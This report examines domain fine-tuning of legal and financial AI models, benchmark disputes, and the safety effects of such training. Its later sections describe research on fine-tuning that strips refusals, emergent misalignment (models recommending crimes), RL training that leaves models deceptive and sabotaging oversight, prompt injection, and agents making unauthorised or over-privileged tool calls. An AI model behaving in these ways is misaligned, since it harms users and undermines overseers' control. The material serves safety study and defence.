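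A related experiment shows that training can put a firm's private information into a model's weights. Harvey and a partner, Engram, had Qwen3.8-27B study a synthetic law firm's files and write structured notes, then trained it further on the contents. Harvey reports that the model met over 15% more criteria on searches for past work, completed nearly 10% more tasks, and processed 58% less text. A real firm could delete a note or hide it from lawyers on the other side of an ethical wall, but it has no comparable way to remove one client's matter from a trained model.

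### Why Kimi K3 has four different LAB scores

The untrained Kimi K3 has received four scores on the benchmark where Tenet scored 19.7%. Artificial Analysis gave it 26.7%, the highest score in that evaluation at the time, and Kimi (2026) advertises this result. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page lists the model at 14.9%, and Vals AI gave it 10.8% and 12.9%.

The evaluators used different harnesses and judges. According to Harvey, Artificial Analysis ran models in its own harness, Stirrup, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Kimi adds that the model had no document-generation skills. Vals AI uses Harvey's harness, provides skills for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, and averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

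With 60 independent criteria per task, an agent would complete 10.8% of tasks if it passed each criterion 96.4% of the time, and 26.7% if it passed each 97.8% of the time. A judge that leniently passed one or two more criteria in every hundred could therefore produce the whole gap.

Kimi K3 scored almost twice as much with Artificial Analysis as with Mercor, while Claude Fable 5 scored about the same with both (14.2% and 14.4%). General leniency doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it would have raised other models' scores too. Either the harness or the judge must have suited Kimi K3 in particular. Faults in Vals AI's original software are a less likely explanation. That software ended a run if the model's input overflowed or if the model stopped without a formal finish, but repairing it and removing the unsolvable criteria together raised Kimi K3's score by only two points. Having both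 sets of judges grade the same Kimi K3 documents would show how much of the gap comes from the grading.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its rules. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the hallucination check and a panel of three judges, so even its own current scores are not comparable with the 26.7%. Tenet's 19.7% is therefore useful only next to a Kimi K3 score from the same harness and judges, and it doesn't show that training made Kimi K3 worse. Harvey's choice of the Vals AI figure was reasonable, since Vals AI follows Harvey's procedure closely. Vals AI's board of October 30 doesn't include Tenet.

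### Thomson

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, trained a broader model by adapting Qwen3.5-397B, an open general model, for law, tax and journalism (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*). A smaller version is based on Qwen3.6-35B.

The developers combined all the methods described above except training from scratch. They filtered, deduplicated and rephrased domain text for continued training. They then added expert-written examples and used reinforcement learning on tasks that included long research assignments with tools, rewarding accurate citations. They also realigned the model with values the company chose. Unlike Harvey, they updated all the weights. At each stage they also tested skills outside the target fields, because a model that trains only on legal work tends to lose other abilities, a problem known as forgetting.

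The final training run for the large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. That is only about 1% of the total cost of development, which Chen and colleagues estimate at around $40 million, including staff, experts, vendors and experiments. They expect to reuse most of the development work for later models.

Thomson averaged 78.4% on ten legal tests, compared with 73.3% for its base model, and improved on all ten. The largest gain was on LAB, from 70.6% to 85.7%. These must be percentages of criteria met, since no model completes anywhere near that share of LAB tasks. Without LAB, the average legal gain falls from 5.1 points to 4.1. Here too, scores vary with the evaluator. Kimi K3 met 83.7% of LAB criteria in Thomson Reuters' tests and 93.5% in Vals AI's.

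The legal average puts Thomson level with Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, at 78.3%. On several individual skills it trails general models by more than its average suggests:

| Legal test | Base model | Thomson | Best general model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB | 70.6% | 85.7% | Opus 4.8, 86.9% |
| Reasoning | 66.5% | 73.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.8% |
| Classification | 68.7% | 70.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.2% |
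| Contract understanding | 68.4% | 71.0% | Kimi K3, 77.2% |
| Deep research | 87.3% | 88.9% | Opus 4.8, 90.8% |

These rivals were already several months old, and their makers have since released stronger models. Thomson's advantage is partly price and control, because Thomson Reuters can run the model on its own machines and decide when to change it.

Thomson's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, factuality from 76.2% to 73.7% and mathematics from 94.9% to 94.0%. The legal training may not have caused all of these declines. Snowdon, a version of the same base model that the developers had retrained for values, scored 40.9% on coding and 71.7% on factuality, so most of the decline in coding and all of the decline in factuality already appear there. Most of the gain on long documents also appears in Snowdon, which scored 74.6%, compared with 53.0% for the base and 75.3% for Thomson. That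 gain accounts for most of the rise in Thomson's general average, from 73.5% to 76.7%.

Chen and colleagues also had experts compare answers side by side. On legal questions, the experts preferred Thomson to GPT-5.6 Sol in 57% of comparisons and the reverse in 33%. On general questions, the split was 47% to 34%. These preferences are better evidence of usefulness than a rubric score, but they can't show how much training contributed, because the experts compared Thomson with rivals and not with its own base model.

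### Larix and the limits of narrow prompts

*From Numbers to Judgment* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), a small financial study, tried both specialised instructions and training. It presents Larix, a system for analysing European listed property companies. The rules for these companies differ by country. A French company with SIIC tax status must by law pay out most of its recurring income. Aroundtown, which is registered in Luxembourg and manages property mainly in Germany and the Netherlands, has no such duty, so an analyst who applies the French rule to it will get a precise but wrong answer.

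Taghavi and Bhavani first compared two kinds of prompt on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, using five tasks for each of 19 companies. One was a general prompt for property analysis, and the other was a narrow prompt for the kind of task at hand, such as analysing accounts or valuing assets. The narrow prompts raised the average score on the three numerical tasks from 78.9% to 94.7%. The average stayed at 47.4% on the two judgment tasks, which required the model to identify an accounting adjustment and to assess whether a company might break its promises to lenders.

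The 15.8-point gain was the best of four runs, and the smallest gain was 3.5 points. For two of the three numerical tasks, the model had no company documents and had to recall the figures from training. Narrow prompts seem to have helped it remember the right measure for each type of company. An agent that could open the annual report would probably need that help less.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by reinforcement learning on just 70 examples. They used the group-relative formula with eight attempts per example, and a fixed program, not a language model, compared each answer with the correct one. On 25 examples held back from training, the judgment average rose from 58.6% to 72.8%. The researchers had also used these 25 examples to choose when to stop training, which could have inflated the result. But the model also improved on companies it had never seen,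 where its score for assessing lenders' conditions rose from 38.1% to 78.5%. For companies under unfamiliar national rules, that score stayed at 51.7%.

Taghavi and Bhavani conclude that prompts help with numbers while training helps with judgment, but their evidence for this division is weaker than their conclusion suggests. In the three repeat runs, narrow prompts also raised the judgment average by up to 10.5 points. Giving Opus the complete analytical framework in one long prompt raised its score on the accounting adjustment from 78.9% to 89.5%, a difference of two companies out of 19. The two halves of the study used different models, so the effect of training on Opus is unknown. When the researchers used the small model's most probable answers instead of sampling, the judgment gain from training fell from 14.2 to 7.5 points.

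Larix provides quite good evidence that a few dozen examples can help a small model if a program can check the answers exactly. Most legal work can't be checked this way, so Tenet's training depended on a rubric and a judge.

### Training against a rubric

Harvey continued with American open models. In November 2026, *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成* (何, 2026) reported that Muse Spark Open had completed more than 30% of LAB tasks after Harvey trained it. Vals AI had measured the untrained model at 25.0% in October. The difference is about six of 120 tasks, which a change of evaluator could explain. Muse Spark Open was one of four US open-weight models in Harvey's November results. Rubric scores reportedly rose, but for two of the models, a grader comparing the new work with the old found no significant preference for the new.

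That finding could mean that the improvement was real but too small for the comparison to detect, or that the extra criteria didn't matter much to a reader. A model can gain points by stating a contract's date in the summary as well as in the table, or by attaching a severity rating to every risk, and a partner who reads the memo may not care. Or the training may have made something else worse. A rubric doesn't penalise unclear writing or invented details unless a criterion covers them. These omissions are more serious in reinforcement learning than in ordinary testing, because thousands of graded attempts push the model towards whatever earns points, and nothing stops other qualities from getting worse.

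Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding concise documents, as in Tenet's training, and by using different judges for training and for the final test, so that a model can't succeed merely by scoring well with one of them. Kimi 2.6 graded Tenet's training, while LAB's standard protocol uses two other models. Different judges still apply the same kind of rubric, though, so they cannot detect a quality that the rubrics leave out. To detect such a quality, developers need lawyers to compare documents the model wrote before and after training without knowing which is which.

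Such comparisons matter more because Harvey wrote LAB, built training tasks to the same pattern, trained the model and ran the evaluation. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* says openly that the company designed LAB both as a shared test and as a basis for developing better agents, and there is nothing improper about that. Holding back 120 tasks prevents the model from memorising their answers, but it can still learn the style of LAB's rubrics, such as their frequent use of severity ratings and dollar totals.

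Tests by other organisations are the best available check on Harvey's claim, and they support a more modest version of it. Tenet nearly doubled the number of LAB tasks it completed, gained about six points on Redline Bench and on APEX Agents once the harness is taken into account, and gained almost nothing on PRBench's hard questions. The measures differ, and all-pass scores exaggerate small changes, so the near doubling on LAB may reflect an improvement no larger than the six-point gains. With 60 independent criteria per task, a model could go from completing 10.8% of tasks to 19.7% by meeting one more criterion in every hundred.

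Tenet's lead over general models was also short-lived. By the end of October, ten weeks after its launch, Muse Spark Open had scored 25.0% on Vals AI's board without domain training, and Gemini 4 Argon had scored 27.1%. Both beat Tenet's 19.7% by more than the two points that repairing the test had added to Kimi K3's score. Harvey's task environments, rubrics and training software work with any open model, so it could respond by training Muse Spark Open. Those parts of the investment last, but a firm that pays for a specialised model should expect to train a new one every few months.

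## What does domain fine-tuning do to a model's safety?

Domain fine-tuning often makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. The effect ranges from negligible to severe, depending on the model, the data and the training method. A firm that trains a new model every few months takes this risk each time.

After domain fine-tuning, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests, lose general skills, or get worse at telling true statements from plausible false ones. It may also start giving harmful answers to innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures refusal, capability and misalignment separately, because a model can get worse on one but not the others.

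### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the makers' own policies prohibit, such as help with malware or fraud. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose in every case:

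| Model | Training data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or examples that reward helpfulness may conflict with its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Fraud and economic harm were among the categories where safeguards weakened most, which is a concern for financial models. Deliberate sabotage did far more damage, with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

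Later work confirms that fine-tuning on professional data can make a model less safe, but doesn't always. Most of the evidence is from medicine. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions in Japanese conversations. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically trained Qwen3-8B scored worse than its base model on every safety measure. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base model, while three others were less safe than theirs.

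*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested legal and financial models that other developers had trained and published. The legal and financial versions of Llama 2 refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard test, but the legal version complied with 17% of 201 harmful requests about law. A financial version of Gemma 2 complied with 21% of the standard requests and 72% of 142 harmful financial ones. These results cover the models only after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the weakness the training caused, but they do show that a general safety test can miss problems in the field where people will use the model.

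*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found a smaller effect. Paramkusham trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights on public data from healthcare, law and finance. In the models that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case. One model's safety initially appeared to collapse because the scoring program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe and counted refusals with a curly one as compliance.

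Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit fluent but false answers. Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about two points after training on law or finance. Thomson's lower factuality and coding scores are broadly similar losses, and they don't make a model more likely to help with fraud.

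### Does reinforcement learning preserve safeguards better?

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead studies reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. It reports that this training maintained or improved safeguards on five sets of harmful requests.

In the mathematical argument, a model has several ways of responding to a request. Training multiplies the probability of each by e^(*g*/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *g* is the chance that a way of responding earns the reward, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward, the share of safe responses stays the same.

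Suppose instead that 90% of responses are safe and earn the reward 60% of the time, while the unsafe ones earn it 80% of the time. With β at 0.2, training raises the odds of an unsafe response by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the share of safe responses falls to 77%. A legal rubric could have this effect if a memo that followed every instruction scored higher than one that declined an improper instruction. Cho and colleagues tested neither legal work nor rubrics, so their result is encouraging for Larix, whose answers a program could check, but is weaker evidence about Tenet.

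### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, though the requests did not ask for vulnerabilities. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained this way praises dictators and recommends crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

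Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to professional advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, health and personal finance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

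Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. This training included no bad answers written by others, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

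Risky financial advice has become a standard dataset for these experiments. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version with 6,000 questions, whose answers recommend such things as putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. The resulting rates are high:

- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial data. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.
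- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 34.5% for a model trained on bad financial advice, 26.8% for bad medical advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice, over 1,344 answers each.
- In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation. Qwen3-8B still gave 18% misaligned answers after training on risky finance, with a margin of eight points either way, but five other combinations of model and bad advice showed almost no effect.

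The percentages can't be used to rank the models because the question sets and graders differ, but they make it unlikely that the original result was specific to GPT-4o or to code.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that researchers can examine individually. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the highest-ranked ones to see which affected the model's behaviour.

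The most influential feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the trained models. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its first training texts. When it is then trained to give bad financial advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice lowers the training error. That character would also give bad answers on other subjects, so the model's answers there change too.

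The persona experiments from 2026 support this account. When researchers removed a small set of persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. When they added the same directions to a model that had not been trained on bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites related work in which different kinds of bad data led models towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. According to that work, training reaches a general tendency more easily than one confined to a single task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as unsettled, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

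### Does good domain data cause it?

In the control experiments, copies of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. None of these experiments shows that training on sound contracts or accurate financial analysis makes a model malicious. The security-course result suggests that even flawed examples do little damage when the context gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

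A firm's own archive may contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, before the ordinary test detected any misalignment. In an archive of real legal memos, probably far fewer than 25% contain serious errors, and the errors lack the consistent slant of a dataset designed to mislead. These results are still a reason to check training data for accuracy as well as for offensive content.

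Reinforcement learning carries a different risk. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, the models became more deceptive, hallucinated more and sabotaged oversight more often, though they did not become broadly misaligned. A legal model that learns to satisfy a grader without doing the work might change in similar ways. Nobody has shown such changes for Tenet or Thomson, but a rubric score would not detect them.

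### What happened to Thomson

Thomson is a useful case because Chen and colleagues published safety scores for the original Qwen3.5-397B, the value-retrained Snowdon and the finished Thomson.

| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |

To retrain the values, the developers used the Public AI Constitution, a statement of principles from an open project. They first collected prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour and similar prompts that did not, and recorded the model's average internal activity on each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*. They then edited a weight matrix *W* so that

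*v*ᵀ(*W* + Δ*W*) = (1 − λ)*v*ᵀ*W*

where λ is the fraction of the behaviour's signal to remove. With λ at 0.8, a fifth of the signal remains. Many different edits satisfy this equation, and the developers chose those that should disturb the model's other predictions least.

After the edit, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Experts corrected some of the model's answers to fit the constitution, and other language models rewrote more of them. The corrected version was the preferred answer in each pair.

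The closest description of how the developers measure political neutrality covers Perspective Bench, a set of questions about disputed geopolitical topics. Five language models grade each answer and vote on its ideological lean. Snowdon gained about 75 points on Perspective Bench but 34 on the political neutrality test in the table, so the two are different measurements. Neutrality here means agreement with the developers' chosen standard, which doesn't show whether the model would help somebody launder money.

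Robustness combines two tests of legal caution. In one, a user tells the model to draft an argument based on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. In the other, the model must notice which facts are missing from a legal question. For a law firm, the drop from 66.7% to 60.3% is probably the most worrying result in the table, although the average doesn't show which test got worse. Snowdon's score suggests that the value retraining lowered robustness and that later training recovered about three quarters of the loss. The smaller Thomson model improved on its base, from 48.7% to 56.3%, so specialised training doesn't always reduce this kind of caution.

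The adversarial test covers 11,167 cases, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), requests for private data, harmful instructions and questions that invite unsupported claims. Thomson failed about 740 cases and Qwen failed about 450, so a 2.6-point fall in the pass rate means over 60% more failures. One model, GLM-5.2, generated many of the prompts and graded all the answers, and the developers did not compare its grades with human judgements. The test also uses fixed attacks, while a real attacker can adjust the next attempt after a refusal.

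How much safety Snowdon appeared to lose depended heavily on the test. The developers selected it partly with a test of unsafe requests, on which refusals fell by only 0.8 points. On the adversarial test in the same non-reasoning mode, its score fell from 93.6% to 78.8%. The largest loss was in the reliability of information, which a refusal test doesn't cover, but its score on harmful content also fell by 14 points. Thomson regained most of the loss after further training, including reinforcement learning for safety.

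### Remedies and their measured effects

Mixing safety examples into the training data helps in some cases. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of very harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data reduced the rate after training to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Paramkusham's version of this remedy made matters worse, raising compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average. He added preferred answers from a collection that includes ordinary helpful conversations, rather than refusals specifically. In law and finance, these runs also used over 60,000 domain examples, compared with 15,000 in the runs without the remedy, so the extra domain training may explain some of the increase.

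A second approach limits how much training can change the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites research in which a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions let a model learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. Chen and colleagues tried low learning rates and low-rank adaptation to protect Thomson's general skills, but these weakened the legal training about as much as they reduced forgetting. Training the model hard and then averaging its weights with those from before this stage worked better. Their evidence concerns general skills, and they did not show that averaging preserves refusals.

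Developers can also repair a model after training. Chhabra and colleagues find the direction in the original model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then strengthen it in the fine-tuned model's weights. This needs no further training and is mathematically close to Thomson's value edit, except that it adds a signal instead of removing one. The repair cut the financial Gemma model's compliance with harmful financial requests from 72% to 7%, and raised its refusals of harmless requests by only 1.3 percentage points. It was less effective on the legal Llama model, where attacks by a program that searches for text to defeat the safeguards still succeeded 43% of the time, down from 66%.

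Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

But a low misalignment score may only mean that the test used the wrong context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Misalignment returned when added instructions described the model as a coding assistant, and it was more common in models trained on more insecure code. A specialised agent nearly always runs with instructions from its own field. Developers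 should therefore retest it with those instructions, on both harmful requests from the field and ordinary questions, and compare the results with the base model's. Limits on the agent's permissions are a second safeguard if these tests miss something.

### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. According to The Next Web, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of roughly one third of the computing used to train the original. Harvey's training of Tenet almost certainly used far less than that, so most of the duties stay with Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

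The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects its safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, while the three weeks of training behind Thomson lowered its adversarial score by less than three points. A law firm can't learn from Moonshot's documentation of Kimi K3 how Harvey's training changed the model's refusals. The firm would have to get those results from Harvey or run the tests itself.

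## How are an agent's actions restricted, and what harm does that prevent?

Developers restrict an agent by placing a check between the model and everything it can affect. The check is ordinary software, such as a database's permission system or a program that inspects each tool call, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It prevents harm that would require a forbidden action, even if training has weakened the model's refusals or an attacker has taken control of the agent, but it doesn't prevent harm that the permitted actions can cause.

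Restrictions on agents follow the rule of least privilege, which says a program should get only the permissions its task needs. Developers can list those permissions more easily for a specialised agent than for a general one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass to the tool, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can give another agent.

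### The worst-case argument

Let *A* be the set of actions that the check lets through, and let *L*(*s*) be the loss that a sequence of actions *s* causes. However the model chooses its actions,

loss ≤ the largest *L*(*s*) over all sequences *s* of actions in *A*

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can calculate the limit without knowing how often the model makes mistakes or how fine-tuning changed it. Removing an action from *A* either lowers the limit or leaves it unchanged.

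The inequality holds only if every effect the agent has on the world passes through the check and the agent can't change or bypass the check. It covers sequences of actions, so a developer can't find the limit by considering each action separately. It gives no information about the average loss, which still depends on how good the model is.

Instructions in the prompt don't reliably prevent unauthorised tool calls. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of agents that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4.0% and 37.0%. The rate was zero when a separate program removed the other tools before they reached the model.

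Models also don't reliably choose the less powerful tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models do this more often after a temporary failure, which is a problem for an agent that repairs failing systems.

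Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the model's decision and its effect separately. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, ten times each, and encountered a malicious instruction in something they read. Hagverdiyev recorded the next action each model chose, then submitted it under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside their task, 1,649 succeeded with the broad credential and none succeeded with the limited credentials. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so their failure can't be attributed to the restriction.

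The count of zero harmful actions is partly true by definition, since the limited credentials excluded exactly the actions that counted as harmful. The credentials also blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests, which is more informative. But the scenarios specified the correct scope for each task, and a firm would have to work out that scope itself, for tasks it hasn't seen yet.

### Methods of restriction

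The simplest restriction is a read-only credential, which lets the agent query a database but not change it. This prevents accidental deletion but not disclosure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that anything an account can read may also leak through the model's output. A law firm's read-only agent therefore still needs a limit on whose files it can read.

An allowlist permits only the actions named in it. A blocklist permits everything except the actions named in it, so it works only if the developer has thought of every dangerous action in advance. Coding products use both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports a blocklist in Claude Code and settings in Copilot CLI that allow or deny individual tools.

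A list of permitted tools is a coarse control, since a single payment tool can make a $10 refund or a $10 million transfer. Developers can restrict each tool further with typed parameters, which accept only certain kinds of value. A restart tool might accept only the names of six services, and a payment tool might accept only amounts up to $5,000 and payees from an approved list. An automated check can test these values exactly, but it can do much less with free text.

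A limit on each action also needs a cap on the total. If an agent can lose at most *m* per action and take at most *n* actions a day, its direct losses can't exceed *n* × *m* a day. With the $5,000 limit but no cap, an agent could lose $1 million in 200 payments. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies capped at $50,000 each can lose $500,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting such caps with restrictions on files and network access, and warns that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do.

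A dry run works out what an action would do without doing it, for example by counting the rows that a deletion would remove. It prevents harm only if a person or program then decides whether to allow the action, and the agent does exactly what it previewed. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that enforces the second condition. When an agent proposes to email an invoice, a gateway records the recipient, channel, user, session and invoice version, and computes a code from that record with a secret key. A policy program approves or refuses the record. The executor, the only component that can send email, computes the code again and refuses to send the invoice if any detail, such as the recipient, has changed, or if the approval is old or already used.

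Reversible transactions reduce the damage from a mistake after it happens. A database can group several changes so that it applies all of them or none, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. This helps only if the agent can't also destroy the means of recovery, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping the recovery path out of reach of whatever might fail. Some actions can't be undone, such as showing a confidential document to an outsider.

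### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The remaining method deals with prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, log or web page as an instruction. Agents in all three fields are exposed to it. In a lawsuit, the other side writes some of the documents an agent reads, and in many systems any customer can put text into the logs by typing it into a form.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build an agent that follows this principle.

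| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
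| Dual model | The planning model never sees untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Supply a wrong value, such as a false address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading anything untrusted | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

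Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to a manager. Under "plan, then execute", the agent chooses its actions before it sees any calendar entry. It plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious entry can then fill the email with nonsense, but it can't change the recipient or add a second email.

Each pattern deliberately prevents the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. If the researchers are right, specialisation makes agents safer by giving up generality, which does not require domain knowledge in the model.

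### One repair agent with three sets of permissions

Suppose a company's live systems have 1,000 faults a year and an agent investigates each one. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the agent can't repair a fault, an engineer repairs it, which costs $1,000 in labour and downtime. The example compares three versions of the agent that use the same model and give engineers the same diagnosis, so the value of the diagnosis is left out.

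The first version has read-only access and does not repair faults, but it can still leak customer data from the logs. A leak costs $300,000 and happens once per 100,000 faults.

The second version also has a tool that restarts services from an approved list, up to ten times a day. This version repairs 400 faults but restarts the wrong service in 20 other cases, at an average cost of $1,000. The list excludes any service whose restart could cost more than $5,000, so the restarts can cost at most $50,000 a day.

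The third version has an administrator shell, a command line with full control of the system. It repairs 700 faults, makes the same 20 small mistakes and has the same rate of leaks. Once in 100,000 faults, it also destroys the company's main database, which costs the company $20 million. In this example, that is the worst anyone could do with the shell in a day.

| Access | Faults repaired per year | Savings | Expected loss per year | Savings minus loss | Worst-case loss in one day |
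|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 | $0 | $3,000 | −$3,000 | $300,000 |
| Capped restart tool | 400 | $400,000 | $23,000 | $377,000 | $350,000 |
| Administrator shell | 700 | $700,000 | $223,000 | $477,000 | $20 million |

On average, the shell is the best choice by $100,000 a year. But that result depends almost entirely on the disaster rate being one in 100,000 faults. If the true rate were above about 1 in 67,000, the restart tool would do better. At 1 in 10,000, the shell would cost the company about $1.3 million a year more than it saved. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 67,000, the company would have to see about 200,000 faults without a disaster, which would take 200 years.

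*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance at each step. If each fault counts as one step, the shell has about a 1% chance of destroying the database in any year. The paper adds that *h* is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make past rates misleading. An attacker who can write to the logs may be able to raise *h* whenever they like.

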